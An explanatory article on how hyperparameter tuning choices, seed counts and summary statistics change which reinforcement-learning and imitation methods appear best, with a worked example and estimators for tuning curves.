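# How hyperparameter search affects which reinforcement-learning and imitation methods look best

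## How hyperparameters enter a comparison of learning methods

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from the results of its own actions to collect as much reward as possible. In imitation learning, another branch, it learns from recordings of an expert at work. Researchers in both fields regularly publish comparisons in which they run a new method and several older ones on the same tasks and report which scored best. Every method has hyperparameters, which are values, such as a learning rate, that researchers must set before training because the learning algorithm does not set them. Scores depend on these values, often heavily, so the ranking of the methods can depend on which values the researchers tried, how many they tried, and how they chose the ones used for the reported score.

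### What the methods learn from

The learning program goes by the name of agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment: an Atari game, say, or a simulated robot and the floor under it. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, which puts the environment in a new state and yields a number, the reward. A policy is the rule for choosing actions. In most current work a neural network computes it, taking in the state and putting out a probability for each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

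$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Published Atari scores add up the rewards in each episode (one game, or one attempt at a task) without discounting them. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that researchers therefore judge most agents on a somewhat different quantity from the one the agents optimise.

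A benchmark is a fixed collection of environments on which many research groups test their methods. Two very common ones are the Arcade Learning Environment, which has dozens of Atari 2600 games, and a set of locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, such as HalfCheetah and Hopper, in which a simulated body must learn to move forward as fast as it can. Some Atari games award points in ones and others in thousands, so researchers usually rescale each game's scores to give a random player 0 and an average human 1 before averaging across games.

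Methods differ in what they learn from. In ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own experience, so a poor policy also produces poor data. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded experience that includes rewards, and the agent cannot try anything new in the environment. Imitation learning uses an expert's demonstrations instead of rewards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways of using them. Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrations as labelled data and trains a network to predict the expert's action from the state. Adversarial imitation trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the agent when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Someone therefore has to choose a learning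 rate for each of the two networks.

### Three hyperparameters and how they go wrong

A setting is one choice of values for all of a method's hyperparameters. A trial consists of training and scoring the method once with one setting.

The learning rate, α, is the size of the step by which training changes the network's internal weights θ to reduce an error L:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L$$

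If the learning rate α is too high, each update overshoots and performance can swing wildly or collapse, while a rate that is too low leaves the policy barely improved when the allotted training ends. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) ranked the learning rate as the most influential hyperparameter for every algorithm it tested on 54 Atari games.

An entropy bonus is an extra term in the training objective that favours spread-out action probabilities, so the agent keeps exploring. Its weight is a hyperparameter. If the weight is too small, the policy may settle on the first behaviour that earns any reward and never find a better one. If it is too large, the bonus outweighs the reward and the agent keeps acting almost at random.

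The discount factor, γ, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value at γ = 0.99 but less than 0.003% at γ = 0.9, so with the lower setting an agent in a game with late rewards will in effect ignore them. However, many methods estimate the value of a state partly from their estimates for the states that follow it, and a γ close to 1 passes on more of the error in those later estimates. François-Lavet and colleagues explain that this makes training less stable and inflates the estimates.

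The most important hyperparameter varies by task. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) studied PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used online method. In each environment, one or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation in performance, but which ones differed between environments. The learning rate mattered most on the Acrobot task, while the clip range, which limits how far one update may move the policy, mattered most on Pendulum.

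### Chance in a reported score

A single score depends on the method, the hyperparameter setting, the environment and the seed, which is the number that fixes the random events of one training run. If method A scores 3,000 and method B scores 2,500, the gap may come from the setting, the environment or the seed rather than from the methods.

Runs of one method with one hyperparameter setting can differ when only the random seed changes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) traces these differences mainly to the network's random initial weights and the experience each agent encounters. In its test of DQN (Deep Q-Network, the method that made Atari a standard test) on a small navigation task, about one run in twenty failed badly. The chance that ten runs contain no such failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so most ten-run experiments on that task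 would overstate DQN's average performance and understate its variability. It took about 30 runs to estimate the average accurately.

Few researchers do that many runs. Three to ten per task is usual, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), because runs take so much computing. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Results from so few seeds can be unreliable, as *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found. A sweep with three seeds had suggested that a new method, which learns from comparisons between outcomes, was less sensitive to its setting than its two rivals. A preregistered test with ten seeds per setting did not support this. The new method was less sensitive than PPO on one task and more sensitive on another.

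The environments used in a comparison are also a sample. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, on different subsets of the Atari games and found that their ranking could change dramatically with the subset.

A search selects one hyperparameter setting from a great many, and a different search, or the same search with different random outcomes, would have selected another.

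### From search to published number

The search space is the range of values allowed for each hyperparameter, together with a probability distribution over those values. Grid search picks a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination, so the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. Eimer and colleagues note that seven hyperparameters at three values each already require 3⁷ = 2,187 runs. Random search draws settings independently from the search space, so the researcher can choose the number of trials regardless of the number of hyperparameters. In hand tuning, a person changes a value, looks at the result and tries again, and usually nobody records the number of attempts.

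After the search, the researcher follows a routine that Patterson and colleagues call the two-stage approach. The researcher picks the setting with the best score, trains the method again with that setting on new seeds, and reports the mean of the new runs. The new seeds matter because the winning setting's first score was probably due in part to luck. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), a comparison of methods for simulated attacks on computer networks, is a typical case. It uses 250 search trials for each algorithm, then re-runs the best setting on five new seeds.

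Many published results rest on a mixture of default hyperparameter values and informal hand tuning, according to *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024). Researchers rarely put equal effort into each method. They spend months with a new method and perhaps an afternoon with the baseline, the older method it has to beat. Patterson and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary method, "DeepQ", on a task called Lunar Lander. DeepQ looks much better than a downloaded copy of DQN whose default values suit some other environment. Once DQN uses a setting tuned for Lunar Lander, it performs much better and DeepQ's apparent advantage disappears.

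### Summarising runs and comparing rankings

One extreme score can distort the mean of a few runs, and many papers now report the interquartile mean instead, which averages the scores left after dropping the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. If eight runs score 5, 80, 85, 90, 90, 95, 100 and 255, their mean is 100, although six of them score below that. The interquartile mean is the average of 85, 90, 90 and 95, which is 90. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for pooled, rescaled scores from many tasks, where it needs fewer runs than the median to give a stable answer. On a single task it can mislead, because it leaves out failures like the run that scored 5. Patterson and colleagues object to using it in such cases, because a user would want to know if a method fails completely one time in eight.

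Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings of the same methods agree. It looks at every pair of methods and asks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. With n methods, C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite order, and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four methods make six pairs. If only the top two methods trade places, five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the winner drops to last place while the others keep their order, tau is 0. Tau gives a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom. Among ten methods, swapping first and second place leaves tau at 0.96, so tau can be high even when the reported best method is wrong.

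### How the problem became widely known

Specialists had long known that these methods were sensitive to their settings, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) made it common knowledge. The researchers took four popular online methods, including PPO and ACKTR, kept nearly everything at its default value, and changed one thing at a time, such as the size of the policy network. The final scores on Hopper for different network sizes (mean ± standard error, five runs per entry) were as follows:

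| Units in each hidden layer | PPO | ACKTR |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 2790 ± 62 | 1608 ± 66 |
| 100, 50, 25 | 2592 ± 196 | 2287 ± 946 |
| 400, 300 | 61 ± 33 | 2577 ± 529 |

PPO would have clearly won in a paper that used the small network and lost badly in one that used the large network. On HalfCheetah, switching from the small network to the large one also lowered PPO's score from 2201 to −1180. PPO might still work with large networks if other settings were changed too. Henderson and colleagues found that each update moved the large network's policy about 33 times as far as the small one's, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, and they suggested that the learning rate or the clip range might need to change with network size. Because hyperparameters interact, a comparison that changes only one can make a method look worse simply because its settings no longer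 suit each other.

Henderson and colleagues' best-known experiment changed only the seed. They trained one method, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard significance test found a significant difference between them (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often. All the deep reinforcement learning papers they reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) noted. The review also found that papers often omitted the range of hyperparameter values considered. Henderson and colleagues asked researchers to report every hyperparameter, tune baselines until they at least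 matched their originally published scores, and use many seeds along with significance tests.

The advice is now standard teaching, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the work for its warning that a single lucky seed is not evidence. But the problem persists. Castro holds that an algorithm's performance often depends more on its hyperparameters than on its mathematical properties, and cites an example from Atari. SimPLe appeared to beat Rainbow when both had little training data, until other researchers tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger. Larger studies have since found that whole rankings of methods change with the hyperparameters.

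Meanwhile, the number of hyperparameters to set has grown. Adkins and colleagues counted 16 in DQN (2013) and 20 after the addition of prioritised replay (2016), which revisits surprising experience more often. They counted 25 in Rainbow (2017), 34 in Agent57 (2020) and 41 in DreamerV3 (2023). These counts exclude the network's architecture, which greatly changed PPO's results on Hopper. A grid with only three values for each hyperparameter would contain about 43 million settings for DQN and about 850 billion for Rainbow.

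Nobody searches spaces of that size exhaustively, so researchers tune a few hyperparameters and leave the rest at inherited values. But the familiar hyperparameters are not always the ones that matter. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* found that for several algorithms on continuous-control tasks, tuning only the learning rate and a few standard optimisation values can miss the main source of variation in the score.

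## Deciding which question the comparison should answer

Which of two methods is better can depend on how much tuning the user can do. Someone who needs a method to work the first time and someone with a month of computing time to search for a good setting may prefer different methods based on the same trials, and both can be right. If a method is run many times, each time with a setting drawn at random from its search space, the scores form the method's score distribution. Most published comparisons reduce this distribution to one number per method, and different ways of doing this can rank the methods differently.

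### A running example

Method A's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 80. Method B scores 95 with one setting in ten and 20 with the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the seed doesn't affect a setting's score.

Real methods can resemble either of these. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) plotted the scores of several methods over all their settings on four benchmark tasks. One method, SBEED, often did well at only one or a few settings, especially on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Another method, QRC, had scores that varied less across settings. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, S, Mai and colleagues (2019) drew the same contrast between optimizers, the rules that update a network's weights. Their imaginary optimizer E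 reaches the lowest error, but only within a narrow range of hyperparameter values, while optimizer F does reasonably well almost everywhere.

Write X for the score of one trial with a random setting, s(h) for the average score of setting h over seeds, and Q(u) for the score at or below which a fraction u of random trials fall. Four common summaries then come out as follows:

| Summary | Notation | Method A | Method B |
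|---|---|---|---|
| Average over random settings | $\mathbb{E}[X]$ | 70 | 27.5 |
| Best setting | $\max_h s(h)$ | 80 | 95 |
| Best after k trials | $\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1,\dots,X_k)]$ | from 70 towards 80 as k grows | from 27.5 towards 95 as k grows |
| Mean of the top quarter | $4\int_{3/4}^{1} Q(u)\,du$ | 77.5 | 50 |

A wins on the average and on the top quarter. B wins on the best setting.

### Which user needs which summary

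The average matters to someone who can train only once and has little idea how to set the method up. That person gets at least 60 with A, but has a nine in ten chance of getting 20 with B.

A method's score at its best hyperparameter setting matters to someone who wants to know what the method can do at all, or who is willing to run as large a search as it needs. Adkins and colleagues give the example of a practitioner who wants the highest possible score on one benchmark and has no trouble with tuning. A best-setting score demonstrates what is possible. In their guide to experiments, Patterson and colleagues separate such demonstrations from studies of an algorithm's properties and warn against confusing the two.

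A paper can report only the best setting among those it tried. If one group tries 10 settings and another tries 1,000, they are measuring different things, even if both describe their methods as tuned. "Best" also needs a definition when results vary across seeds. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) compared four learning rates for DQN on Cart Pole. Someone interested in the best runs would choose 2⁻¹⁰, and someone wanting to avoid total failures would choose 2⁻⁷. The usual rule, the highest average over seeds, gives 2⁻⁹.

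Most users fall between these extremes and can run perhaps ten or fifty trials. They need the best-of-k score, which is the expected score of the best setting found in k random trials. At k = 1 it equals the average, and as k grows it approaches the score of the best setting. In the running example, A scores higher when k is small, but B overtakes it as k grows. The next section calculates the k at which this happens.

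S and colleagues recommend this kind of summary because neither ease of tuning nor peak performance is enough by itself. For example, an optimizer that performs equally badly with every hyperparameter value is the easiest to tune but useless. On their nine tasks, which included image and language problems, tuning only the Adam optimizer's learning rate was the most reliable choice, even with a large tuning budget.

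The mean of the top quarter suits someone who expects to tune competently but does not want the result to depend on one lucky trial. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* used it to compare offline reinforcement-learning and imitation methods, with about 200 trials per method and dataset and so about 50 in the top quarter. Over the whole search, scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the pairs of method and dataset. Within the top quarter, the two varied about equally, so the researchers could treat the good settings almost as repeated runs of one good setting. They checked this by comparing the top-quarter ranking of methods with a ranking from separate runs with new seeds. On continuous-control tasks the two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.94 when they scored methods by the interquartile mean and 0.83 when they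 used the average shortfall from expert performance.

That shortcut fails for a method like B. Only a tenth of B's settings are good, so bad settings make up three-fifths of its top quarter, and the mean comes to 50, a score that no setting of B produces. The top-quarter mean represents tuned performance fairly only when at least a quarter of the settings work well. JumpStart's search was also partly adaptive, which puts more trials in promising regions, so its top quarter is probably stronger than that of a purely random search.

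Other studies use a percentile. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) used the 95th, the score that only one in twenty random settings exceeds. By that measure B beats A, 95 to 79, but at the 75th percentile A beats B, 75 to 20. The choice of percentile can matter just as much with real data. On one of the study's tasks, the score was 0.45 at the 90th percentile and 1.19 at the 95th.

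*Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows how the choice of summary can hide a real advantage. It tested 50 random settings of each method on each task. Most methods did reasonably well with the right setting, but the newly proposed methods had higher scores at the 75th percentile. Reporting only the best settings would have missed most of that difference.

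### Conditioning on each method's best setting

The two-stage approach judges each method at its winning setting, h*, and so compares

$$\mathbb{E}[X_A \mid h = h_A^*] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[X_B \mid h = h_B^*]$$

Each expectation describes a method with one particular setting, which Patterson and colleagues call a fully-specified algorithm. They compare the method to a species of rat and the fully-specified algorithm to a subspecies. The common lab rat is docile, but that is weak evidence about rats in general. Similarly, "B scores 95 and A scores 80" describes only one setting of each method and leaves out the nine-tenths of B's settings that score 20.

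Reporting each method at its own best hyperparameter setting favours sensitive methods that perform very well when tuned, because the result does not show how much search was needed to find that setting. Averaging over random settings favours insensitive methods, because the average includes settings that any competent user would abandon after one bad run. The choice between these two approaches therefore partly determines which kind of method looks best.

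The choice of question also affects what researchers build. If only the score at the best setting counts, researchers gain nothing by making a method easier to tune, and a change that raises that score looks like progress even if it makes good settings rarer. Adkins and colleagues found signs of this in PPO, where the modifications that improved the tuned score also made the method more dependent on tuning.

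### Jordan and colleagues' alternative

Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, made the fullest case against the two-stage approach, which they call tune-and-report. They wanted to know which methods perform well across many environments with little or no tuning for each one. Tune-and-report cannot show this, because it doesn't count the experience used for tuning.

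They support the point with a thought experiment about a method that counts every parameter of its policy as a hyperparameter. This method needs no learning rule, because the search does all the learning. Once the search happens to find the best policy, the method scores perfectly in every test run. The search also does some of the learning for ordinary methods. Tuning an entropy bonus on a task reveals how much exploration the task needs, and tuning a learning rate reveals how large the policy updates can safely be. The method's "first" run then uses information from hundreds of earlier runs.

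Jordan and colleagues also object that a confidence interval calculated from the final runs accounts for random variation between seeds but not between hyperparameter searches, so someone who repeated the whole procedure could get a score well outside that interval.

Their remedy is to test only "complete" algorithms, which need nothing from the user except basic facts about the environment, such as the number of possible actions. The simplest way to complete an existing method is to define a probability distribution over its hyperparameters and have the method draw a setting from it at the start of each run. Every run then counts as a test, and the average over runs is the average over random settings, the first row of the table above. A method may also tune itself, as long as it does so within the time allowed for a single run and carries nothing over to the next.

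They tested 11 complete algorithms on 15 small environments, including Cart Pole, simple grid mazes and a pinball game, running each algorithm 10,000 times on each one. To combine results across environments, they converted each score into its percentile within the other algorithms' score distributions. They then set the weights by solving a game in which one player picks an algorithm and an opponent picks the environments and reference algorithms that make it look worst.

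Sarsa-Parl2 came first with 0.46 and Q-Parl2 second with 0.44. Both combine a classic method that estimates the value of each action with Parl2, which sets the learning rate automatically. The third-placed algorithm scored 0.16, and PPO came last with 0.05. The top two beat all the others with 95% confidence, but even 10,000 runs per environment were not enough to rank the other nine against one another, or Sarsa-Parl2 against Q-Parl2.

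Jordan and colleagues report that all 11 algorithms performed close to optimally with a good hyperparameter setting. The algorithms differed in how often a random setting worked and how often it made learning diverge. A tune-and-report comparison in the same experiment would have shown a near tie.

The ranking is weak evidence about PPO as people use it today. The study used lookup tables and linear functions instead of neural networks, and PPO had more hyperparameters to sample than most of the other algorithms. The Parl2 versions of Sarsa and Q-learning had no learning rate to sample, and the learning rate is often the most sensitive hyperparameter. The order also depends on how the tasks are weighted, since Q-Parl2 came second overall but last on two of the pinball tasks. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the hyperparameter ranges by hand, influenced by their own experience,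 and that better ranges would be easy to find.

### Whether random settings resemble real use

Hardly anyone picks one setting at random and keeps it regardless of the result. Adkins and colleagues object that Jordan and colleagues' approach "does not reflect how practitioners tune their algorithms". Someone tuning method B by hand would notice a score of 20 and try another setting.

*How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) raises a related objection to modeling the user with random search, even when the user gets several trials. It compared the tuning progress of a human, random search and Hyperband, which starts many settings on short training runs and continues only with the most promising. Hyperband's progress looked more like the human's, while random search tended to get stuck with mediocre settings. The paper concludes that random search may exaggerate how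 much sensitivity to hyperparameters matters. If so, best-of-k scores from random search are also somewhat unfair to methods like B, though much less so than the plain average.

Jordan and colleagues reply that tuning is sometimes impossible. The simulation may be too slow to run many times, or there may be no simulator. An agent may have to learn over such a long lifetime that a second attempt is impractical, or a bad policy may be dangerous or expensive to deploy. For example, someone training a controller directly on costly machinery cannot run fifty trials and keep the best.

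This reply works for users in that position, but it does not fully justify drawing hyperparameters at random. A user with only one attempt would choose the recommended default, or a setting that had worked on a similar task, and would usually do better than with a random setting. The definition of a complete algorithm allows for this, since a method that always uses one fixed default is also complete. Jordan and colleagues hope that better definitions will become research contributions in their own right. Their average therefore best describes how a method performs when nobody yet knows how to set its hyperparameters. For benchmarks that run on a fast simulator, where readers can easily run dozens of trials, a best-of-k score with a stated k is closer to the performance they will get.

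Researchers can report more than one summary, because their tuning trials already contain the whole score distribution. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) treats hyperparameters as part of the algorithm, much as Jordan and colleagues do, but reports several summaries of the same trials. The study covers Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular online method, and six variants that differ in the critic, the network that estimates how good an action is. It used about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks.

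For each method they plotted the share of runs that scored above each possible threshold. In the running example, all of A's settings score above 50 but none score above 85, while a tenth of B's score above both. On tasks with continuous actions, one variant, SAC-λ-R, had the largest share at every threshold and the highest score at its best settings, so it was the best choice for almost any user. The runner-up was SAC-λ by share of workable settings and SAC-GAE-R by peak score.

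These results hold only for the ranges from which the settings were drawn, and Kleuker and colleagues warn that moving the centre of those ranges could reorder the methods. Castro is more sceptical, arguing that sensitivity to hyperparameters casts doubt on any proposed ranking of methods, particularly one that averages over many environments.

### Families of variants

Papers often propose several versions of a new method. If a paper tests five versions and compares the best one with a single baseline, the new method has more chances to win, even if each version gets as many trials as the baseline.

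Suppose all five versions have the same score distribution as the baseline, and each of the six gets 20 random trials. The highest of the 120 scores is equally likely to come from any of the six, so the new family wins with probability 5/6, or about 83%, even though the idea behind it adds nothing. Re-running the winner on new seeds removes only the part of its lead that came from lucky seeds. The winning setting may really be better than anything the baseline's search found, because the family had 100 trials in which to find it and the baseline had 20.

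Extra versions help even when the search is exhaustive. If H₁ is the set of settings for one version and H₂ the set for another, then

$$\max_{h \in H_1 \cup H_2} s(h) \ge \max_{h \in H_1} s(h)$$

so adding a version can raise the best score but never lower it. For the same reason, as S and colleagues note from other work on optimizers, a general method should never lose to one of its own special cases when both have ideal settings. They add that this is no indication of how hard the ideal setting is to find. The average over random settings behaves differently, since adding a poor version to the family pulls it down.

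A fair comparison treats the choice of version as one more hyperparameter and gives each side the same total number of trials. In the example, either the baseline would get 100 trials or the five new versions would share 20 trials. If the baseline also has well-known variants, they belong in its search space too.

The same caution applies to SAC-λ-R, the best of six new variants compared with a single version of SAC. But Kleuker and colleagues centred their ranges on a setting they had tuned for SAC, which put the variants at a disadvantage, and SAC-λ-R also led at every search budget they examined. Its lead on continuous tasks is therefore unlikely to come from the variants' extra chances alone. On tasks with discrete actions, the six variants had just as many chances, but none clearly beat SAC.

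## Comparing methods after equal numbers of random trials

The best-of-k score follows from the score distribution by a short calculation. Let F(x) be the probability that one random trial scores x or less. The best of k trials scores x or less only when every one of them does. Random search draws its settings independently, so the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\max(X_1,\dots,X_k)\le x)=F(x)^k$$

The best-of-k score is the mean of this distribution. Plotted against k, it gives what researchers call a tuning curve.

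In the running example, method A's scores are spread evenly from 60 to 80, so F(x) = (x − 60)/20 in that range and the mean best score from k trials is 60 + 20k/(k+1). Method B scores 95 with one setting in ten and 20 with the rest. The probability that all k trials miss the high-scoring settings is 0.9ᵏ, so the mean best score is 95 − 75(0.9ᵏ).

| Trials per method (k) | Method A | Method B | Chance that B's search finds a good setting |
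|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 27.5 | 10% |
| 5 | 76.7 | 50.7 | 41% |
| 10 | 78.2 | 68.8 | 65% |
| 14 | 78.7 | 77.8 | 77% |
| 15 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 79% |
| 20 | 79.0 | 85.9 | 88% |

B overtakes A at the 15th trial. On average, a group that gives each method 10 trials will find A ahead by about 9 points, while a group that gives each 20 will find B ahead by about 7. Tuning every method for the same number of trials therefore doesn't settle which is better unless the paper also reports how many trials each method got.

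The ranking of real methods can also change with the number of trials. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) ran 50 random trials each of two text classifiers, a logistic regression and a convolutional neural network. The logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 trials, after which the network did. They also used the curve of expected score against budget to estimate how much tuning a published score had required. For one published result, the estimate was about 18 days of GPU time, which the original paper had not mentioned.

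The same number of trials can take longer for one method than for another. If each trial of B takes twice as long as one of A, then A can have 30 trials in the time B needs for 15. Dodge, Card and colleagues account for this by multiplying the number of trials by the average training time. They compared three kinds of input to a sentiment classifier: simple word vectors, a pretrained language model left unchanged, and the same model with further training. The word vectors were best when total training time was under two hours, the unchanged model between about six hours and a day, and the further-trained model at ten days. An earlier paper had recommended leaving the language model unchanged, which in this experiment was good advice for about a day of training time.

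### Estimating the curve from one search

Nobody knows F for a real method, and repeating a whole search hundreds of times to find the average best score would cost too much. But one search of n trials contains enough information to estimate the best-of-k score for every k up to n. Dodge, Card and colleagues replace F(x) with the fraction of observed scores at or below x. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, this gives

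$$V_k=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_{(i)}\left[\left(\tfrac{i}{n}\right)^k-\left(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\right)^k\right]$$

This is a plug-in estimator. It equals the average best score over all ways of drawing k scores from the n with replacement, so the same trial can be drawn more than once.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimator is too low on average for every k above 1. A real search of k trials has k separate chances of a good score, whereas a draw with replacement wastes some of its chances on repeats. Their alternative averages over all the ways of drawing k different trials:

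$$U_k=\sum_{i=k}^{n}x_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose five trials of method B score 20, 20, 20, 20 and 95. For the best of two, the plug-in estimator is the expected higher score of two draws with replacement. Both draws are 20 with probability (4/5)² = 0.64, so the estimate is 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 95 = 47. The unbiased estimator averages the higher score over the ten possible pairs of different trials. Four of those pairs include the 95, so the estimate is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 95 = 50. The difference grows with the number of trials drawn. For the best of five, the plug-in estimate is 70.4, while the unbiased estimate is 95, the highest score observed.

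The bias is largest for sensitive methods. With 25 trials of each method in the running example, the true best-of-25 scores are 79.2 for A and 89.6 for B. The plug-in estimates would average 78.8 and 80.9, shrinking B's lead from 10.4 to 2.1. Tang and colleagues found a case in which the bias reversed the order of two document classifiers, a simple feed-forward network (MLP) and a recurrent network (LSTM) that was harder to tune but better once tuned. They knew the true curves because they simulated new searches from smooth distributions fitted to real search results. With 25 trials per method, the average plug-in estimate put the MLP ahead from k = 20 to k = 25, although the LSTM was better in that range.

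Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased estimator varies more from one search to the next. In their simulations, the plug-in estimator had lower mean squared error. They then ran 100 real trials of each of two text classifiers, one of which was better at every budget, and repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials. Comparisons using the unbiased estimator favored the worse classifier more often, and they recommend the plug-in estimator.

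That test doesn't address Tang and colleagues' example, because the two classifiers in the test never change rank order. It also compares the methods only at k = n, where the unbiased estimate depends only on the highest score. With 100 trials the estimators gave very similar curves, so someone who runs many more trials than the largest k of interest can use either. With fewer trials, the search may miss every good setting, which matters more than the choice of estimator. In the running example, 59% of five-trial searches of B contain no good setting, and both estimators then give B a best-of-k score of 20 for every k.

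Both formulas also assume independent random draws. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a comparison of two optimizers, built its curves by replaying sets of 23 settings in 10,000 random orders, but the researchers had added some of these settings after seeing earlier results. They acknowledge that the curves therefore show how quickly a random order would find the good settings in the finished set, not how a new search would go. They add that other ranges could change the optimizers' ranking, which the next section discusses.

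### Confidence bands and median curves

A single estimated curve doesn't show whether it is based on too few trials. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took two samples of 25 trials per method from searches of the same MLP and LSTM. The comparison depended much more on the sample than on the estimator. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the MLP after 20 trials by the plug-in estimator and after 13 by the unbiased one. In the other, the LSTM never overtook the MLP by either estimator.

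Researchers usually measure such uncertainty with the bootstrap, resampling the observed scores many times and checking how much the estimate changes. The bootstrap fails here because no resample can contain a score higher than the best one observed. Tang and colleagues built 95% bootstrap intervals from 50 trials, but by k = 20 the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

Lourie, Cho and He solved this problem. If a method's scores vary continuously, the value of F at the i-th lowest of n scores follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n + 1 − i, whatever the method. They use this to calculate upper and lower limits for F that hold at all scores simultaneously with a chosen confidence. Raising both limits to the power k gives limits for the best of k trials, which form a band around the whole tuning curve. In simulations with known curves, the bands contained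 the true curve exactly as often as the chosen confidence level specified.

They plot the median best score instead of the mean. Half of all searches do better than the median and half do worse, so the median is easy to interpret for someone who will run only one search. Also, without a known maximum score, the data cannot put an upper limit on the mean, because a very rare, very high score that nobody has yet seen could raise it by any amount.

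Mean and median curves can cross at different numbers of trials. In the running example, B's median jumps from 20 to 95 at k = 7, passing A's, because B's search is then more likely than not to find a good setting. B's mean stays below A's until k = 15. At k = 14, B's search beats A's by about 16 points 77% of the time and loses by almost 60 points the rest of the time. Someone who can accept an occasional failure might therefore choose B with as few as seven trials, even though its average isn't better until fifteen.

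At 80% confidence, the bands need about 6.25 × k trials to bound the curve from above for the first k trials. A search of 25 trials therefore gives an upper bound only up to k = 4, and a search of 50 only up to k = 8. Reaching the crossing at k = 15 in the running example would take about 94 trials per method. Lourie and colleagues measured this on a language model, but the limit depends only on the number of trials and the confidence level, so it should carry over to reinforcement learning. However, reinforcement-learning trials often tie, for example when many score zero. Exact coverage is then no longer guaranteed, although a looser kind of band remains valid.

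They suggest a tentative rule of thumb for comparing two methods. The evidence is weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands do not overlap. Each condition must hold over a substantial part of the curve. With 48 trials each, the language model DeBERTaV3 beat its predecessor DeBERTa by the strong standard at every budget, so a few dozen trials can be enough when one method is clearly better.

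### Extending the curve beyond the trials

How much would one more trial add? Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning*, derive the expected gain after k trials as

$$\int F(x)^k\,(1-F(x))\,dx$$

In the running example, an eleventh trial adds 0.15 points to A's expected score and 2.6 to B's, so stopping both searches at ten trials ends B's while it is still improving quickly. With real data, F again has to be estimated from the trials already run. Navon and Bronstein prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the error of their estimate is at most 6√(ln k / k) with high probability. This bound stays above 1 until k reaches about 190, so it is uninformative for searches of ordinary size.

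To say more from fewer trials, a researcher has to assume something about the shape of the score distribution. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, assume that close to the best setting the average score falls off as a quadratic function of the hyperparameters. The settings whose scores lie within a gap g of the best then fill an ellipsoid, and a random trial lands in it with probability proportional to

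$$g^{\gamma/2}$$

where γ is the number of hyperparameters that matter near the best setting. To this they add normally distributed noise for the seed. Four quantities describe the resulting curve, and a researcher can fit them to the better trials and extend the curve past the end of the data.

The best of k trials typically lands where this probability is about 1/k, so the gap shrinks in proportion to k to the power −2/γ. Halving the gap takes twice as many trials if two hyperparameters matter, and four times as many if four matter. Method A follows the two-hyperparameter pattern, since its distance from 80 is 20/(k+1).

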